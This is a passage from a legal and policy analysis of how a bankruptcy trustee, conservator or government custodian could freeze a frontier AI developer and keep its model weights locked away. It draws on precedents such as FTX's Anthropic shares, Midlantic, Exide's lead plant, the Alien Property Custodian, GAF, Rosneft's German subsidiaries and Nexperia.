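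Stopping profitable work, or locking up an asset that buyers want, is much harder to defend. Creditors could ask the court to remove the trustee or to convert the reorganization into a liquidation. A reorganization plan must also give every creditor who votes against it at least as much as a liquidation would. If an auction of the weights would bring creditors $20 billion, a plan that kept the weights locked up would need another source for that money. The trustee's best defense would be another law, such as a safety law, that forbade the work or the sale.

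### FTX's Anthropic shares

The FTX bankruptcy shows how the duty to creditors applies to an asset whose value is hard to predict. FTX and its trading arm had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before they collapsed. By 2024 their stake was about 7.8% of the company. An attempt to sell the stake in 2023 had failed when buyers' due diligence stalled, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024).

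Some customers objected to a new sale but reached a compromise with FTX, and the court approved the sale procedures in February 2024. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that FTX could then choose "the most optimal and appropriate time" to sell. In March, FTX agreed to sell about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million. The largest buyer, at $500 million, was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. FTX sold the rest by June, bringing the total to about $1.34 billion.

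Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). At that price, FTX's old stake would have been worth about $43.3 billion, or 32 times what it sold for (Minfin, *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд*, 2026). At the offering price of $83 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), it would have been worth about $37 billion. Both figures ignore taxes, limits on selling, and how selling so many shares would have affected the price.

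This doesn't mean that FTX's managers broke their duty, since nobody could have known the later price in 2024. Most creditors also had little reason to wait. The judge had ruled that each claim was worth what FTX owed on the day it filed for bankruptcy, according to Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024). If a trustee holds an asset, creditors with fixed claims bear much of the risk that its price will fall, but once they have been repaid with interest, any further gain normally goes to the owners. Fixing claims this way therefore favors an early sale. Even so, some FTX creditors complained bitterly that the managers had sold another asset, the cryptocurrency SOL, too cheaply.

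The example firm's weights would probably lose value if a trustee kept them off the market, so FTX gives little support to the argument that waiting could raise their value. FTX's Anthropic shares rose while Anthropic went on developing new models. Anthropic's prospectus says that its success depends largely on continuing to do so, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

### 23andMe's genetic data

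The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its most valuable asset was the genetic data of about 15 million customers. This data was as easy to copy as an AI model's weights, and could do lasting harm if the wrong people obtained it.

Under Section 363, if a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, the trustee can sell the data only if the sale fits the policy, or if a consumer privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the judge has approved it. The judge may not approve a sale shown to violate other law. 23andMe's policy allowed a transfer in bankruptcy, but the court still ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after several states pressed for one.

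The drugmaker Regeneron won the first auction in May with $256 million. Bidding then reopened, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states had gone to court to argue that 23andMe needed customers' individual consent to sell their data. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data, which satisfied many of the states but not California. 23andMe arranged to put the data into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary, so that the data would stay with the same business under a new owner. The judge approved the sale in June.

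Privacy law influenced the terms of the sale and probably discouraged some buyers, but the data still went to the highest bidder. The ombudsman could advise the judge but not block the sale. Congress could create a similar ombudsman to examine bidders for dangerous AI models and recommend conditions. But a buyer's promise to follow the old owner's policies would do little to halt an AI project if those policies allowed work on the next model. Congress would also have to treat a sale of the company that holds the weights as a sale of the weights, so that an owner couldn't avoid the rules by selling a subsidiary.

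### Whether the company's charter changes the duty

Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, which means its charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

A public-benefit charter would help most before bankruptcy, when directors could cite it to justify locking away a profitable but dangerous model. In a reorganization, directors who stayed in charge could make the same argument, but they would need a plan that gave dissenting creditors what they would get in a liquidation. A trustee would have even less freedom to lock the model away, because the Bankruptcy Code treats a public-benefit corporation like any other business.

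Nonprofits have more protection because creditors can't force them into bankruptcy, and a trustee can transfer their property only as the law outside bankruptcy allows. That law often gives the state's attorney general a say. If a nonprofit owned a model's weights for a charitable purpose, the attorney general could object to a buyer whose plans conflicted with it. But the creditors would still be entitled to payment, and the charitable purpose might itself be to develop AI.

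It also matters which organization owns the weights. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls a public-benefit corporation that runs the business. The protection for nonprofits would cover the foundation's shares, but probably not weights that belonged to the corporation.

### The monthly cost with every contract intact

The example firm takes in $2.5 billion a month. It spends $2 billion on computing, about $0.17 billion on staff and about $0.33 billion on other costs. In a development freeze, the revenue continues and the firm breaks even. In a full freeze, the revenue stops and the firm loses $2.5 billion a month, of which about $2.17 billion is for computing and staff.

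A company that stops using its computers may still owe part of the bill. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) puts the share of Anthropic's computing commitments owed regardless of use at about 80%, based on an earlier total. At the same share, the example firm would still owe $1.6 billion a month for idle computers.

Under the development freeze, the example firm would also soon stop breaking even. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. If the example firm depended as heavily on five customers and they all left, it would lose about $0.63 billion a month. They might well leave if they expected no new models. Mowshowitz (2026),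 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors.

How long a developer could survive a freeze depends on its savings. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and raised another $107.3 billion in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That money would pay for its five largest computing deals for a little over two years, even if they were delivered in full. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025, when it had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company losing that much money depends on new investors, who would be hard to find during a freeze.

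### Ending the computing contracts

A custodian can reduce these costs by repudiating burdensome contracts. Under 12 U.S.C. 4617(d), a conservator or receiver has a reasonable period to decide, "in its sole discretion", which contracts are burdensome and whether ending them will help it manage the company's affairs in an orderly way. The rules for banks, in 12 U.S.C. 1821(e), are much the same. A custodian that accepts services while it decides must pay the contract price for them, but it can still repudiate the contract later.

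Damages are usually limited to direct losses, excluding lost profits, and the limit is even stricter for leases. Under the U.S. Code, the owner of leased property gets the rent up to the date of repudiation and nothing for the rest of the term, even if the lease makes all the rent due at once.

For Anthropic, this difference could be worth more than $100 billion. Its deal with Broadcom consists of five-year equipment leases with about $161.2 billion in rent, Tom's Hardware reported. Its deals with Google and Amazon set minimum payments that it owes regardless of use. Under a law like section 4617, Broadcom could lose most of its future rent. Google and Amazon would claim the unpaid minimums as direct losses, and the custodian would reply that much of this was lost profit. If Congress passed such a law, suppliers would probably avoid leases or ask for more money in advance.

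The bankruptcy equivalent is rejection under 11 U.S.C. 365, which needs the court's approval. In a liquidation, most contracts automatically count as rejected unless the trustee adopts them within 60 days. In a reorganization, the trustee has longer to decide but must generally start paying full rent on leased equipment after 60 days. The law treats a rejected contract as if the company had broken it just before the bankruptcy, so the supplier joins the other unsecured creditors. Its claim can include lost profits, less whatever it earns by renting the computers to someone else.

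Neither power lets a custodian keep the useful part of a contract and drop the rest. If a cloud provider supplies training, customer service and storage under one agreement, ending it could cut off access to the stored weights and logs, so the custodian would need to arrange separate storage first. The same rule limits the savings from a development freeze, since the firm could stop paying for its training computers only if they were under separate contracts.

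If a bankruptcy trustee rejects a licensing contract, section 365(n) lets the licensee keep using the licensed trade secrets, patents or copyrights as they were when the bankruptcy began, as long as it continues to pay. A partner with its own copy of the weights might therefore go on running the model while the trustee kept the firm's copies in storage.

### A full freeze at the lowest cost

Suppose the custodian ends all the computing contracts, lets most of the staff go and keeps 300 people, 50 more than the earlier estimate to allow for error. At one and a half times their usual salary, they would cost about $19 million a month. Storing 100 petabytes of training data, logs and backups at roughly $20 per terabyte would cost about $2 million a month. Lawyers and advisers might cost roughly what they did at FTX, whose outside firms collected about $37 million a month.

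| Millions of dollars a month | Development freeze, contracts intact | Full freeze, contracts intact | Full freeze, 300 staff, no computing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing or storage | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2 |
| Staff | −167 | −167 | −19 |
| Left after computing and staff | 333 | −2,167 | −21 |
| Other costs | −333 | −333 | −37 |
| Result | 0 | −2,500 | −58 |

The cheapest full freeze would cost about $700 million a year. The firm currently spends enough in one month to fund that freeze for more than three and a half years. Federal law generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and paying 3,700 people for that time would add a one-time cost of about $300 million, though a custodian who was only closing the business might be exempt.

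The table leaves out the suppliers' claims. If the computing contracts had five years left, the firm would have promised $120 billion. The suppliers would lose $24 billion if they could rent the computers to others for 80% of the old price, and $60 billion if they could get only half. Demand for computing has been strong, so the $24 billion loss is more plausible when one developer stops. If several stopped at once, the market would fill with idle computers and the claims would rise.

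Section 4617 ranks the custodian's expenses, including the cost of preserving assets, ahead of general creditors. The guards would therefore get paid before the suppliers, but only if the firm had cash. The custodian could probably pay the suppliers' claims only by selling the weights. Ending the contracts makes the freeze much cheaper each month, but it creates large creditors with a strong reason to demand a sale. Some of them might want to buy the weights themselves.

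### How the need for cash restarts the business

The obvious way for a custodian without public money to pay for the freeze would be to put one model back into service. At the example firm's usual prices and serving costs, sales equal to about 4% of its old revenue would cover the $58 million a month. The custodian might start with a few hospitals that had no good substitute. Creditors would then ask why it was turning away other customers who would pay as much for the same model, and a custodian with a duty to maximize value would have no good answer.

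In a development freeze, it would be tempting to earn money from the idle training computers, for which the example firm pays $1 billion a month. Anthropic has said that customers want more computing than it can supply, Tom's Hardware reported, so a frozen developer in a similar position could use some of its training computers to serve them. If the example firm used a quarter of its idle computers to serve paying customers at current prices, it would earn another $0.63 billion a month, enough to replace the revenue from the five large customers it might lose.

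The firm could also rent the computers to another developer, if its contracts allowed this. The rent would help the creditors, but the other developer could use the computers to train its own model. If it did, the custodian would be funding the halt by speeding up AI development elsewhere.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the developers will be unable to slow down because of the money already committed to computing. A custodian who takes over one of these companies faces the same pressure, since the company still has the same bills to pay.

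### What public funding would change

If the Treasury paid the $700 million a year, the custodian would no longer need customers. Paying for all the existing computing contracts would cost another $24 billion a year, mostly for unused computers. The draft mandate leaves those contracts out for good reason, but the government would still have to decide how much of the suppliers' losses to cover.

The payments would have to be grants, because the custodian might have to sell the weights to repay a loan. Congress would also need to fund the whole period of custody in advance. Otherwise, a budget dispute could leave the people guarding the weights without pay.

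Even if the company's running costs were covered, a bankruptcy trustee would still have a duty to creditors and would have to consider a $20 billion offer for the weights. The government could outbid the other buyers and lock the weights away, which would satisfy the creditors but make the government the owner. It could also pay the creditors' claims in full, which would cost $24 billion or more in the example. The creditors would then have no reason to demand a sale, although the shareholders could still seek compensation.

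Congress could instead change the duty itself, as the draft mandate does by forbidding any sale and protecting the weights from creditors. This might cost the government relatively little for companies that borrow after such a law passes, because lenders would know they could not count on the weights and would charge more or ask for other security. Existing lenders would have a much stronger complaint, because they set their terms before the law changed.

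## Hazardous property that cannot be abandoned

If Congress forbade any sale of the example firm's weights, the firm's creditors could get nothing for them, but someone would still have to guard them. The 20 people needed to guard two sealed copies would cost about $15 million a year. A bankruptcy trustee would want to end that expense.

The U.S. Code's *Abandonment of property of the estate* (2023) lets a trustee, after notice and a hearing, abandon property that is "burdensome to the estate" or of little value to it. The property generally returns to whoever has the right to possess it, often the bankrupt company. In the example, the weights would go back to a company that could not afford guards and whose managers might want to run the model.

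### The contaminated oil in Midlantic

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources processed waste oil in Edgewater, New Jersey, and Long Island City, New York. In June 1981, New Jersey's environmental department discovered that Quanta had violated its permit by accepting more than 400,000 gallons of oil containing PCBs, highly toxic chemicals that can cause cancer. The department ordered Quanta to stop operating at Edgewater. Quanta filed for bankruptcy in October, received a cleanup order the next day and went into liquidation a month later.

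Investigators then found another 70,000 gallons of PCB oil at Long Island City, in leaking containers. The mortgages on the site exceeded its value, and the trustee, Thomas O'Neill, could not find a buyer. The bankruptcy judge let him abandon it, reasoning that the city and state were better placed to protect the public. O'Neill withdrew the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York had to spend about $2.5 million decontaminating everything except the soil underneath. The judge later let O'Neill abandon the oil at Edgewater too, although New Jersey argued that Quanta's estate had enough money to make it safe.

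The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the judge should not have allowed either abandonment. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards." Before approving an abandonment, a bankruptcy judge must set conditions that adequately protect the public. Powell relied partly on older cases, including one in which a court stopped a trustee from leaving worthless barges where they would block shipping. He reasoned that Congress knew about such limits when it wrote the abandonment power into the Bankruptcy Code in 1978, and would have said so if it had wanted to remove them.

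A footnote makes the rule much narrower. The exception does not cover a "speculative or indeterminate future violation" of a safety law, and the law must protect the public from "imminent and identifiable harm."

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that the section on abandonment contains no safety exception, although Congress had written such exceptions elsewhere in the Code. He thought advance notice would almost always give the authorities time to step in. He left room for an exception only in an emergency that the trustee alone could prevent, such as dynamite sitting on a furnace in a school basement.

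Rehnquist also thought the two states were protecting their budgets as well as their residents. If the estate had to spend its remaining money on cleanup, the states would in effect get paid before other creditors. The majority did not decide whether New York could recover its $2.5 million.

### Safety laws during a bankruptcy

Under 28 U.S.C. 959(b), a trustee or receiver appointed by a federal court must also manage property according to the laws of the state where it is located, including safety laws, just as an owner would have to. If a state required secure storage for certain models, the trustee would have to provide it. But the example firm's weights may be stored in several states, and a trustee who wanted to save money could move them to the state with the weakest rules.

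Filing for bankruptcy does not protect a company from safety regulators either. The automatic stay stops most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but 11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4) makes an exception for governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers, which include safety and environmental laws. A government can obtain a court order and enforce it, but it can't use the exception to collect money. Suppose the example firm owed fines for unlawful training when it filed for bankruptcy. The government could still make it stop training, but would have to seek payment of the fines alongside the other creditors.

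### How Exide won permission to abandon a lead plant

The battery maker Exide owned a recycling plant in Vernon, less than five miles from downtown Los Angeles. The plant had spread lead and arsenic over nearby communities, and Exide closed it in 2015 under an agreement with federal prosecutors. In May 2020, Exide filed for bankruptcy for the third time in two decades. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fact Sheet for DOJ/EPA Public Meeting on October 13, 2020* (2020) lists 17 idle or unprofitable properties in 11 states that Exide wanted to give up, most of which needed cleanup.

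Five mediators negotiated a settlement for all 17, but the California governor's office rejected it in September. Exide then rewrote its plan so that the Vernon site would go into a trust if the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) promised not to sue the new trustee. Otherwise, Exide would abandon the site.

Judge Christopher Sontchi approved the plan on October 16, 2020, with abandonment as one of the two options. He accepted that the lead was dangerous but found no imminent danger. The worst contamination was inside a tent-like enclosure that contractors inspected daily, and Exide's engineer testified that the site would be safe even if nobody visited for two weeks. Sontchi also delayed any abandonment by two weeks so that the state could prepare to take over.

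DTSC appealed, arguing that the enclosure had failed several times and that reducing the imminent risk would cost $72 million, while the plan provided only about $29 million. Andrews (2021), in *In re Exide Holdings, Inc*, upheld Sontchi's decision. The first phase of the state's own closure plan would cost $27.3 million, less than the money available. He also held that *Midlantic* does not make a bankrupt company remove every long-term risk. He followed earlier rulings that prevent abandonment only if it would break a safety law and would itself cause imminent harm. Under this approach, another court had let a steel company abandon a site containing radioactive waste.

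Exide never abandoned the Vernon site. DTSC failed to have the plan suspended during its appeal, then promised not to sue, and the trust took over on October 26.

The lack of money probably mattered as much as the lack of imminent danger. Lane Powell's *Exide Bankruptcy Highlights Limitations on Environmental Exception for Abandonment* quotes a letter in which Sontchi said that Exide should pay but had no money left, because its lenders' secured claims ranked ahead of the cleanup. The cost would fall on taxpayers, which he called "neither fair nor avoidable." Nearly 20 states have some form of law that ranks environmental cleanup costs ahead of secured lenders' claims, but California had none.

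Most of the $29 million came from financial guarantees that the state had required long before the settlement. That money did more for the public than *Midlantic* did, and a state could require similar guarantees from AI developers. At $58 million a month, the lowest cost estimated earlier, a guarantee of about $350 million would pay for a 180-day full freeze of the example firm.

### Environmental response trusts

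The trust that took over the Vernon site is an environmental response trust, which DTSC's *FAQs Exide Technologies, LLC Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) describes as a "caretaker entity." The bankrupt company gives the trust its contaminated property and some money. A private trustee then secures the property, cleans it up as far as the money allows and tries to sell it, but does not carry on the old business. At Vernon, the trustee had to report to DTSC every year and whenever something important went wrong.

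Governments are usually the beneficiaries. For example, Tronox's *Environmental Response Trust Agreement (Cimarron)* (2011) covers a former nuclear-fuel site in Oklahoma. Tronox, a chemical company, set up the trust, a private firm is the trustee, and the United States and Oklahoma are the beneficiaries.

The trust from General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, called RACER, received 89 properties in 14 states and $773 million in cash and other assets. Officials set aside $68 million of the money for unexpected costs because they had not yet worked out what cleanup many of the sites needed, according to *Building an Environmental Response Trust* (2024) by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Government agencies approve the trust's budgets, according to EPA's *Consent Decree*. The trust has demolished factories, capped a landfill and sold many of the properties. A car-window manufacturer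 now occupies a former truck plant in Moraine, Ohio.

Tronox, which had inherited polluted sites from the energy company Kerr-McGee, set up five response trusts in 2011. The trusts and several governments received $270 million and 88% of Tronox's interest in a lawsuit alleging that valuable assets had been moved out of Tronox, leaving it unable to pay for the pollution. Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, paid $5.15 billion plus interest in January 2015, according to EPA's *Case Summary*. If an AI developer moved its profitable business elsewhere and left a dangerous model in a company with almost no assets, a similar lawsuit might help pay for guarding the model.

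The Vernon trust had much less money. Its trustee expected the $29 million to last until the end of 2022. According to EPA (2022), the state took over the closure work in May of that year, and from then on the trust only owned the site and paid its taxes and fees. DTSC (2026) reported that work on the plant's remaining unregulated buildings did not end until November 2024.

Most of this structure, apart from the resale of property, would suit a custodian who had to hold model weights without running them. A separate trust handled the lawsuit for Tronox, and its agreement gives it "no objective or authority to continue or engage in" a trade or business. Congress could use the same wording for a trust that held weights.

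Such a trust would also be fairly cheap. If it needed 80 people at $750,000 each a year once the search for missing copies was over, ten years would cost $600 million. A reserve in the same proportion as RACER's would bring the total to about $660 million, which the example firm earns in eight days.

However, a trust for model weights should not try to sell them. RACER can remove much of the danger from land before selling it, but a buyer of model weights would get the dangerous abilities along with the useful ones.

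### Which law would make weights hazardous

*Midlantic* would help only if abandoning the weights broke an existing safety law. Hazardous-waste law doesn't cover weights, because it regulates discarded materials rather than data. An export control might stop a trustee from sending a model abroad, but it would not clearly require anyone to pay for guarding it domestically.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 comes closer. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The state could argue that a trustee who dismissed the guards was violating the framework. But the developer may amend its framework, so a trustee might weaken its commitments. These duties also apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A full freeze would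 put the example firm below that limit within two years, though its models might be as dangerous as before.

Even with a better law, the trustee could argue, as Exide did, that the danger was not imminent. If the weights were encrypted and several people held parts of the key, a judge might conclude that they were as well contained as the lead at Vernon. Good security would then make it easier for the trustee to get permission to stop paying for it. Congress could avoid this by barring trustees from abandoning certain models, however well protected they were at the time of the hearing. It would also have to specify who pays to protect them if the estate has no money.

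### Whether deletion counts as disposal

A trustee who couldn't abandon the weights might offer to delete them. Deletion would cost almost nothing, whereas New York spent $2.5 million dealing with the oil at Long Island City. A trustee could hardly justify destroying weights that bidders wanted, but if the law forbade any sale, deletion would save the estate money. The trustee would still have to wait until the appeals were over and nobody needed the weights as evidence.

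No law sets a standard for disposing of a dangerous model, so the plan for closing the Vernon plant is a useful starting point. Its first phase was to remove the hazardous waste and demolish the buildings that had held it. The second covered unexpected problems, such as contaminated soil under the buildings, and the third was long-term inspection and maintenance. For a model, the first phase would be deleting the known copies, the second searching for others, and the third watching for signs that someone was running a remaining copy.

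The court in *Exide* was satisfied with enough money for the first phase of the cleanup. That would be a poor standard for a model, because any copy left over would be complete, whereas contaminated soil left under a factory is only part of the pollution and mostly stays where it is.

The trust's legal position would be weaker too. A trust that owns polluted land can fence it off, but a trust that owns weights has no physical control over other people's copies. Abandoned weights would also attract anyone with the computers to run them, whereas the main danger at Long Island City was neglect, because people have little reason to steal contaminated oil.

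Environmental law deals with part of this problem by applying to whoever possesses a toxic site, including someone who buys it from a trustee. A law on dangerous models could similarly apply to everyone who held a copy, such as a cloud provider, a business partner with a license or a former employee. The ban on running the model would then outlast the bankruptcy, even for copies the trustee never found.

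## Holding foreign-owned firms for years

Governments have held working companies for years because of who owned them. The United States did this to German-owned companies in both world wars, and Germany and the Netherlands have recently done it to Russian-owned and Chinese-owned companies.

### The Alien Property Custodian

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The act created an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy-owned property in the United States. By late 1918 the first custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, was managing almost 30,000 trusts worth about half a billion dollars.

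Justice Pierce Butler later wrote in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926) that the original act made the custodian "a mere conservator" who could sell property only to prevent waste. Congress found that this restriction sometimes benefited the enemy. In March 1918, less than six months after passing the act, it let the custodian, under the president's direction, dispose of property as though he were its "absolute owner."

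Palmer wanted to use this power to build up an American chemical industry. Before the war, the United States had imported most of its dyes and many medicines from Germany or made them under German patents. In February 1919, after the fighting had ended, chemical and dye companies bought the shares of a new corporation, the Chemical Foundation. It would buy the seized patents and license them to American manufacturers on equal terms. Palmer chose its directors and the trustees who held its voting rights. Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as custodian, was also the foundation's president, so he signed the patents over to a corporation he headed.

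The normal rule was a public sale to the highest bidder, but the president could make an exception in the public interest, and an official acting for him did. The Foundation paid $271,850. The government later sued to undo the sale, alleging that it included about 4,500 patents, according to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925). That is roughly $60 per patent, even if none of the price was for the copyrights and trademarks in the same deal.

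The Supreme Court upheld the sale. The lower courts had found no fraud or conspiracy, and Garvan had no financial interest in the Foundation. The justices would not review the official's reasons for selling privately. The former owners could not complain about the price, because the Constitution lets Congress confiscate enemy property without compensation.

A law that orders a custodian only to hold AI models could change just as quickly. If Congress came to think that keeping the models locked up was helping a foreign rival, it could let the custodian license them to American companies, much as it did with the patents. No wording in the original law can prevent a later Congress from doing this, although a contract with the owners or a compensation rule might make it more expensive.

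### How vesting worked in the Second World War

Vesting, unlike conservatorship, transfers title to the government. In December 1941, Congress extended the vesting power from enemy property to the property of any foreign country or foreign national. An official could make the government the owner by signing an order, without holding a hearing. A foreign owner who was not an enemy could sue afterward to get the property back.

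The law allowed the government to hold, use, run, liquidate or sell the property it had vested, for the benefit of the United States, so it could lawfully hold an asset and do nothing else with it. In practice, much of the property was useful to the war effort. The government took roughly 40,000 patents and patent applications, along with interests in several hundred businesses, and licensed many of the patents to American manufacturers.

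### General Aniline and Film

The largest of these businesses was General Aniline and Film (GAF), which made dyes, chemicals and photographic film. The German chemical company I.G. Farben had set up GAF's parent company in 1929. By the war, most of GAF's shares belonged to a Swiss company, I.G. Chemie, which later became Interhandel. The American government believed the Swiss company was a front for I.G. Farben.

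The Treasury took ownership of nearly all of GAF's shares in February 1942 and removed executives it suspected of loyalty to the German company. Within weeks, President Roosevelt revived the office of Alien Property Custodian and gave it to Leo Crowley, who was also chairman of the FDIC. The custodian chose GAF's directors, who ran the company through its managers. In 1946 the job passed to the Justice Department, which made the attorney general GAF's controlling shareholder.

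The government never seriously considered closing GAF. During the war, the armed forces needed its film and chemicals. After the war, closing it would have put thousands of people out of work and destroyed the value of shares that the government might have to return to Interhandel. GAF kept developing products and competing with private companies such as Kodak, but it could not easily raise money by selling new shares because nobody knew who would eventually own it.

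Critics accused administrations of both parties of using GAF's well-paid posts as patronage. They complained, for example, that Crowley filled GAF's board with associates of Victor Emanuel, the financier behind a utility company that also paid Crowley a salary as its chairman. Louis Johnson, a prominent Democrat and later secretary of defense, ran General Dyestuff, a seized company that sold GAF's dyes. In 1947 Jack Frye, who had built his career running the airline TWA, became GAF's president. Because GAF kept operating under government control, there were many such jobs to fill for more than twenty years, though these appointments don't prove that the men did their jobs badly.

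The government held GAF for so long mainly because of a lawsuit. Interhandel sued in 1948 for the return of its GAF shares, claiming that it was independent of I.G. Farben. The Trading with the Enemy Act required the government to keep property that was the subject of such a suit, so the government could run GAF but not sell it.

The trial judge ordered Interhandel to produce a Swiss bank's records, and dismissed the case when it did not produce all of them. Swiss secrecy law made it a crime to hand them over. In 1958 the Supreme Court revived the case because Interhandel had been unable, rather than unwilling, to comply. Switzerland had meanwhile taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which declined to hear it in 1959 because Interhandel could still win in the American courts.

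Congress changed the law in 1962 so that the government could sell GAF before the suit ended, and the next year the government and Interhandel agreed to share the proceeds. In March 1965, an investment-banking syndicate bought the government's shares for about $329 million, and Interhandel received roughly $120 million. The government had held GAF for 23 years, nearly 20 of them after Germany's surrender.

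The example firm has no hidden foreign owner, but a dispute over compensation or the danger of its models could last as long as the GAF case. A rule that protects an asset until litigation ends would suit a freeze if the asset were a set of sealed weights. GAF was a working company, so under the same rule the government had to run it until the courts finished.

### The vesting powers that remain

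Since 1977 the president has been able to use the old vesting power only during a declared war. For other emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed that year, lets the president freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A freeze stops transactions but does not transfer title or remove the managers.

Congress added a narrow vesting power to IEEPA in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. When the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, the president may confiscate the property of a foreign person, organization or country that planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money held in the United States.

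None of this applies to the example firm, which belongs to Americans. Even if a hostile foreign government owned 10% of its shares and attacked the United States, vesting would give the president those shares and perhaps a tenth of the votes, but not the model weights, which belong to the firm rather than to any shareholder.

A government lawyer might try the freezing power instead. In 2002, a federal appeals court allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in money it held for them. That reasoning fits an AI developer with a few foreign investors much less well, since the developer does not hold its models for their benefit. If a court accepted the argument, the freeze could block payments to cloud providers and quickly halt training, but it would leave the weights with the same managers.

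The Chemical Foundation ruling allowed Congress to take German patents without compensation because their owners were wartime enemies. American owners have a constitutional right to compensation, so Congress could not adapt the law to AI just by replacing the word "enemy" with "developer".

### Germany's trusteeship over Rosneft's subsidiaries

In September 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany put two subsidiaries of the Russian state oil company Rosneft under the trusteeship of its energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency. Rosneft kept its ownership but lost its voting rights. This gave the agency control of stakes in three refineries and about 13% of Germany's refining capacity, according to Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*. The most important refinery, PCK Schwedt, supplies most of Berlin's fuel.

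The agency's task was to keep that fuel flowing. The government also decided to stop using Russian pipeline oil, so the Schwedt refinery, which had relied on it for decades, had to find other supplies. This was a large change to the business, but was meant to let it continue. Germany's highest administrative court upheld the trusteeship in March 2023.

Each order lasted about six months. The government renewed the first one six times, extending the custody to March 2026. It had reasons to keep the periods short, including talks in which Rosneft was supposed to find a buyer for its stakes. But the sale did not happen, and each approaching deadline left suppliers and lenders unsure who would control the refinery. Insider.gr's *Γερμανία* reported that this uncertainty led the government to seek longer-term control.

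In February 2026, the government moved the trusteeship to a new legal basis in the Foreign Trade Act. Volksstimme explains that without the trusteeship, EU sanctions adopted in July 2025 would have covered European subsidiaries of sanctioned Russian companies. Ending the trusteeship, which was originally introduced for six months, could therefore have stopped the refineries from doing business.

Rosneft still owns the subsidiaries, and the trusteeship over them no longer has an end date. Rosneft sued, but its case was on hold by October 2026, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

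### Two kinds of control at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On September 30, 2025, Dutch economics minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). In a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, he said Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled. There were also plans to close or shrink the European sites.

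The order forbade changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for up to a year. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, but regular production could continue. He did not take the shares or replace the managers.

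A court did that separately. Some of Nexperia's directors had asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears company disputes, to step in. In October it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and transferred all the shares but one to an administrator, according to a ministerial letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The owner kept one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and see company information, according to Rechtspraak, the judiciary's website. The court said that the minister's order had not influenced its decision.

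The minister's order kept assets and technology in place, and the court's measures put new people in control. An AI law could divide the work between an agency and a judge in the same way. The owner's single share is also worth copying, because it lets the owner see what the custodian is doing without having control.

But a ban on changes would not halt an AI developer, whose regular business includes training, unless the order forbade training explicitly.

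China responded in October 2025 by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to stop making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing later eased the ban. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

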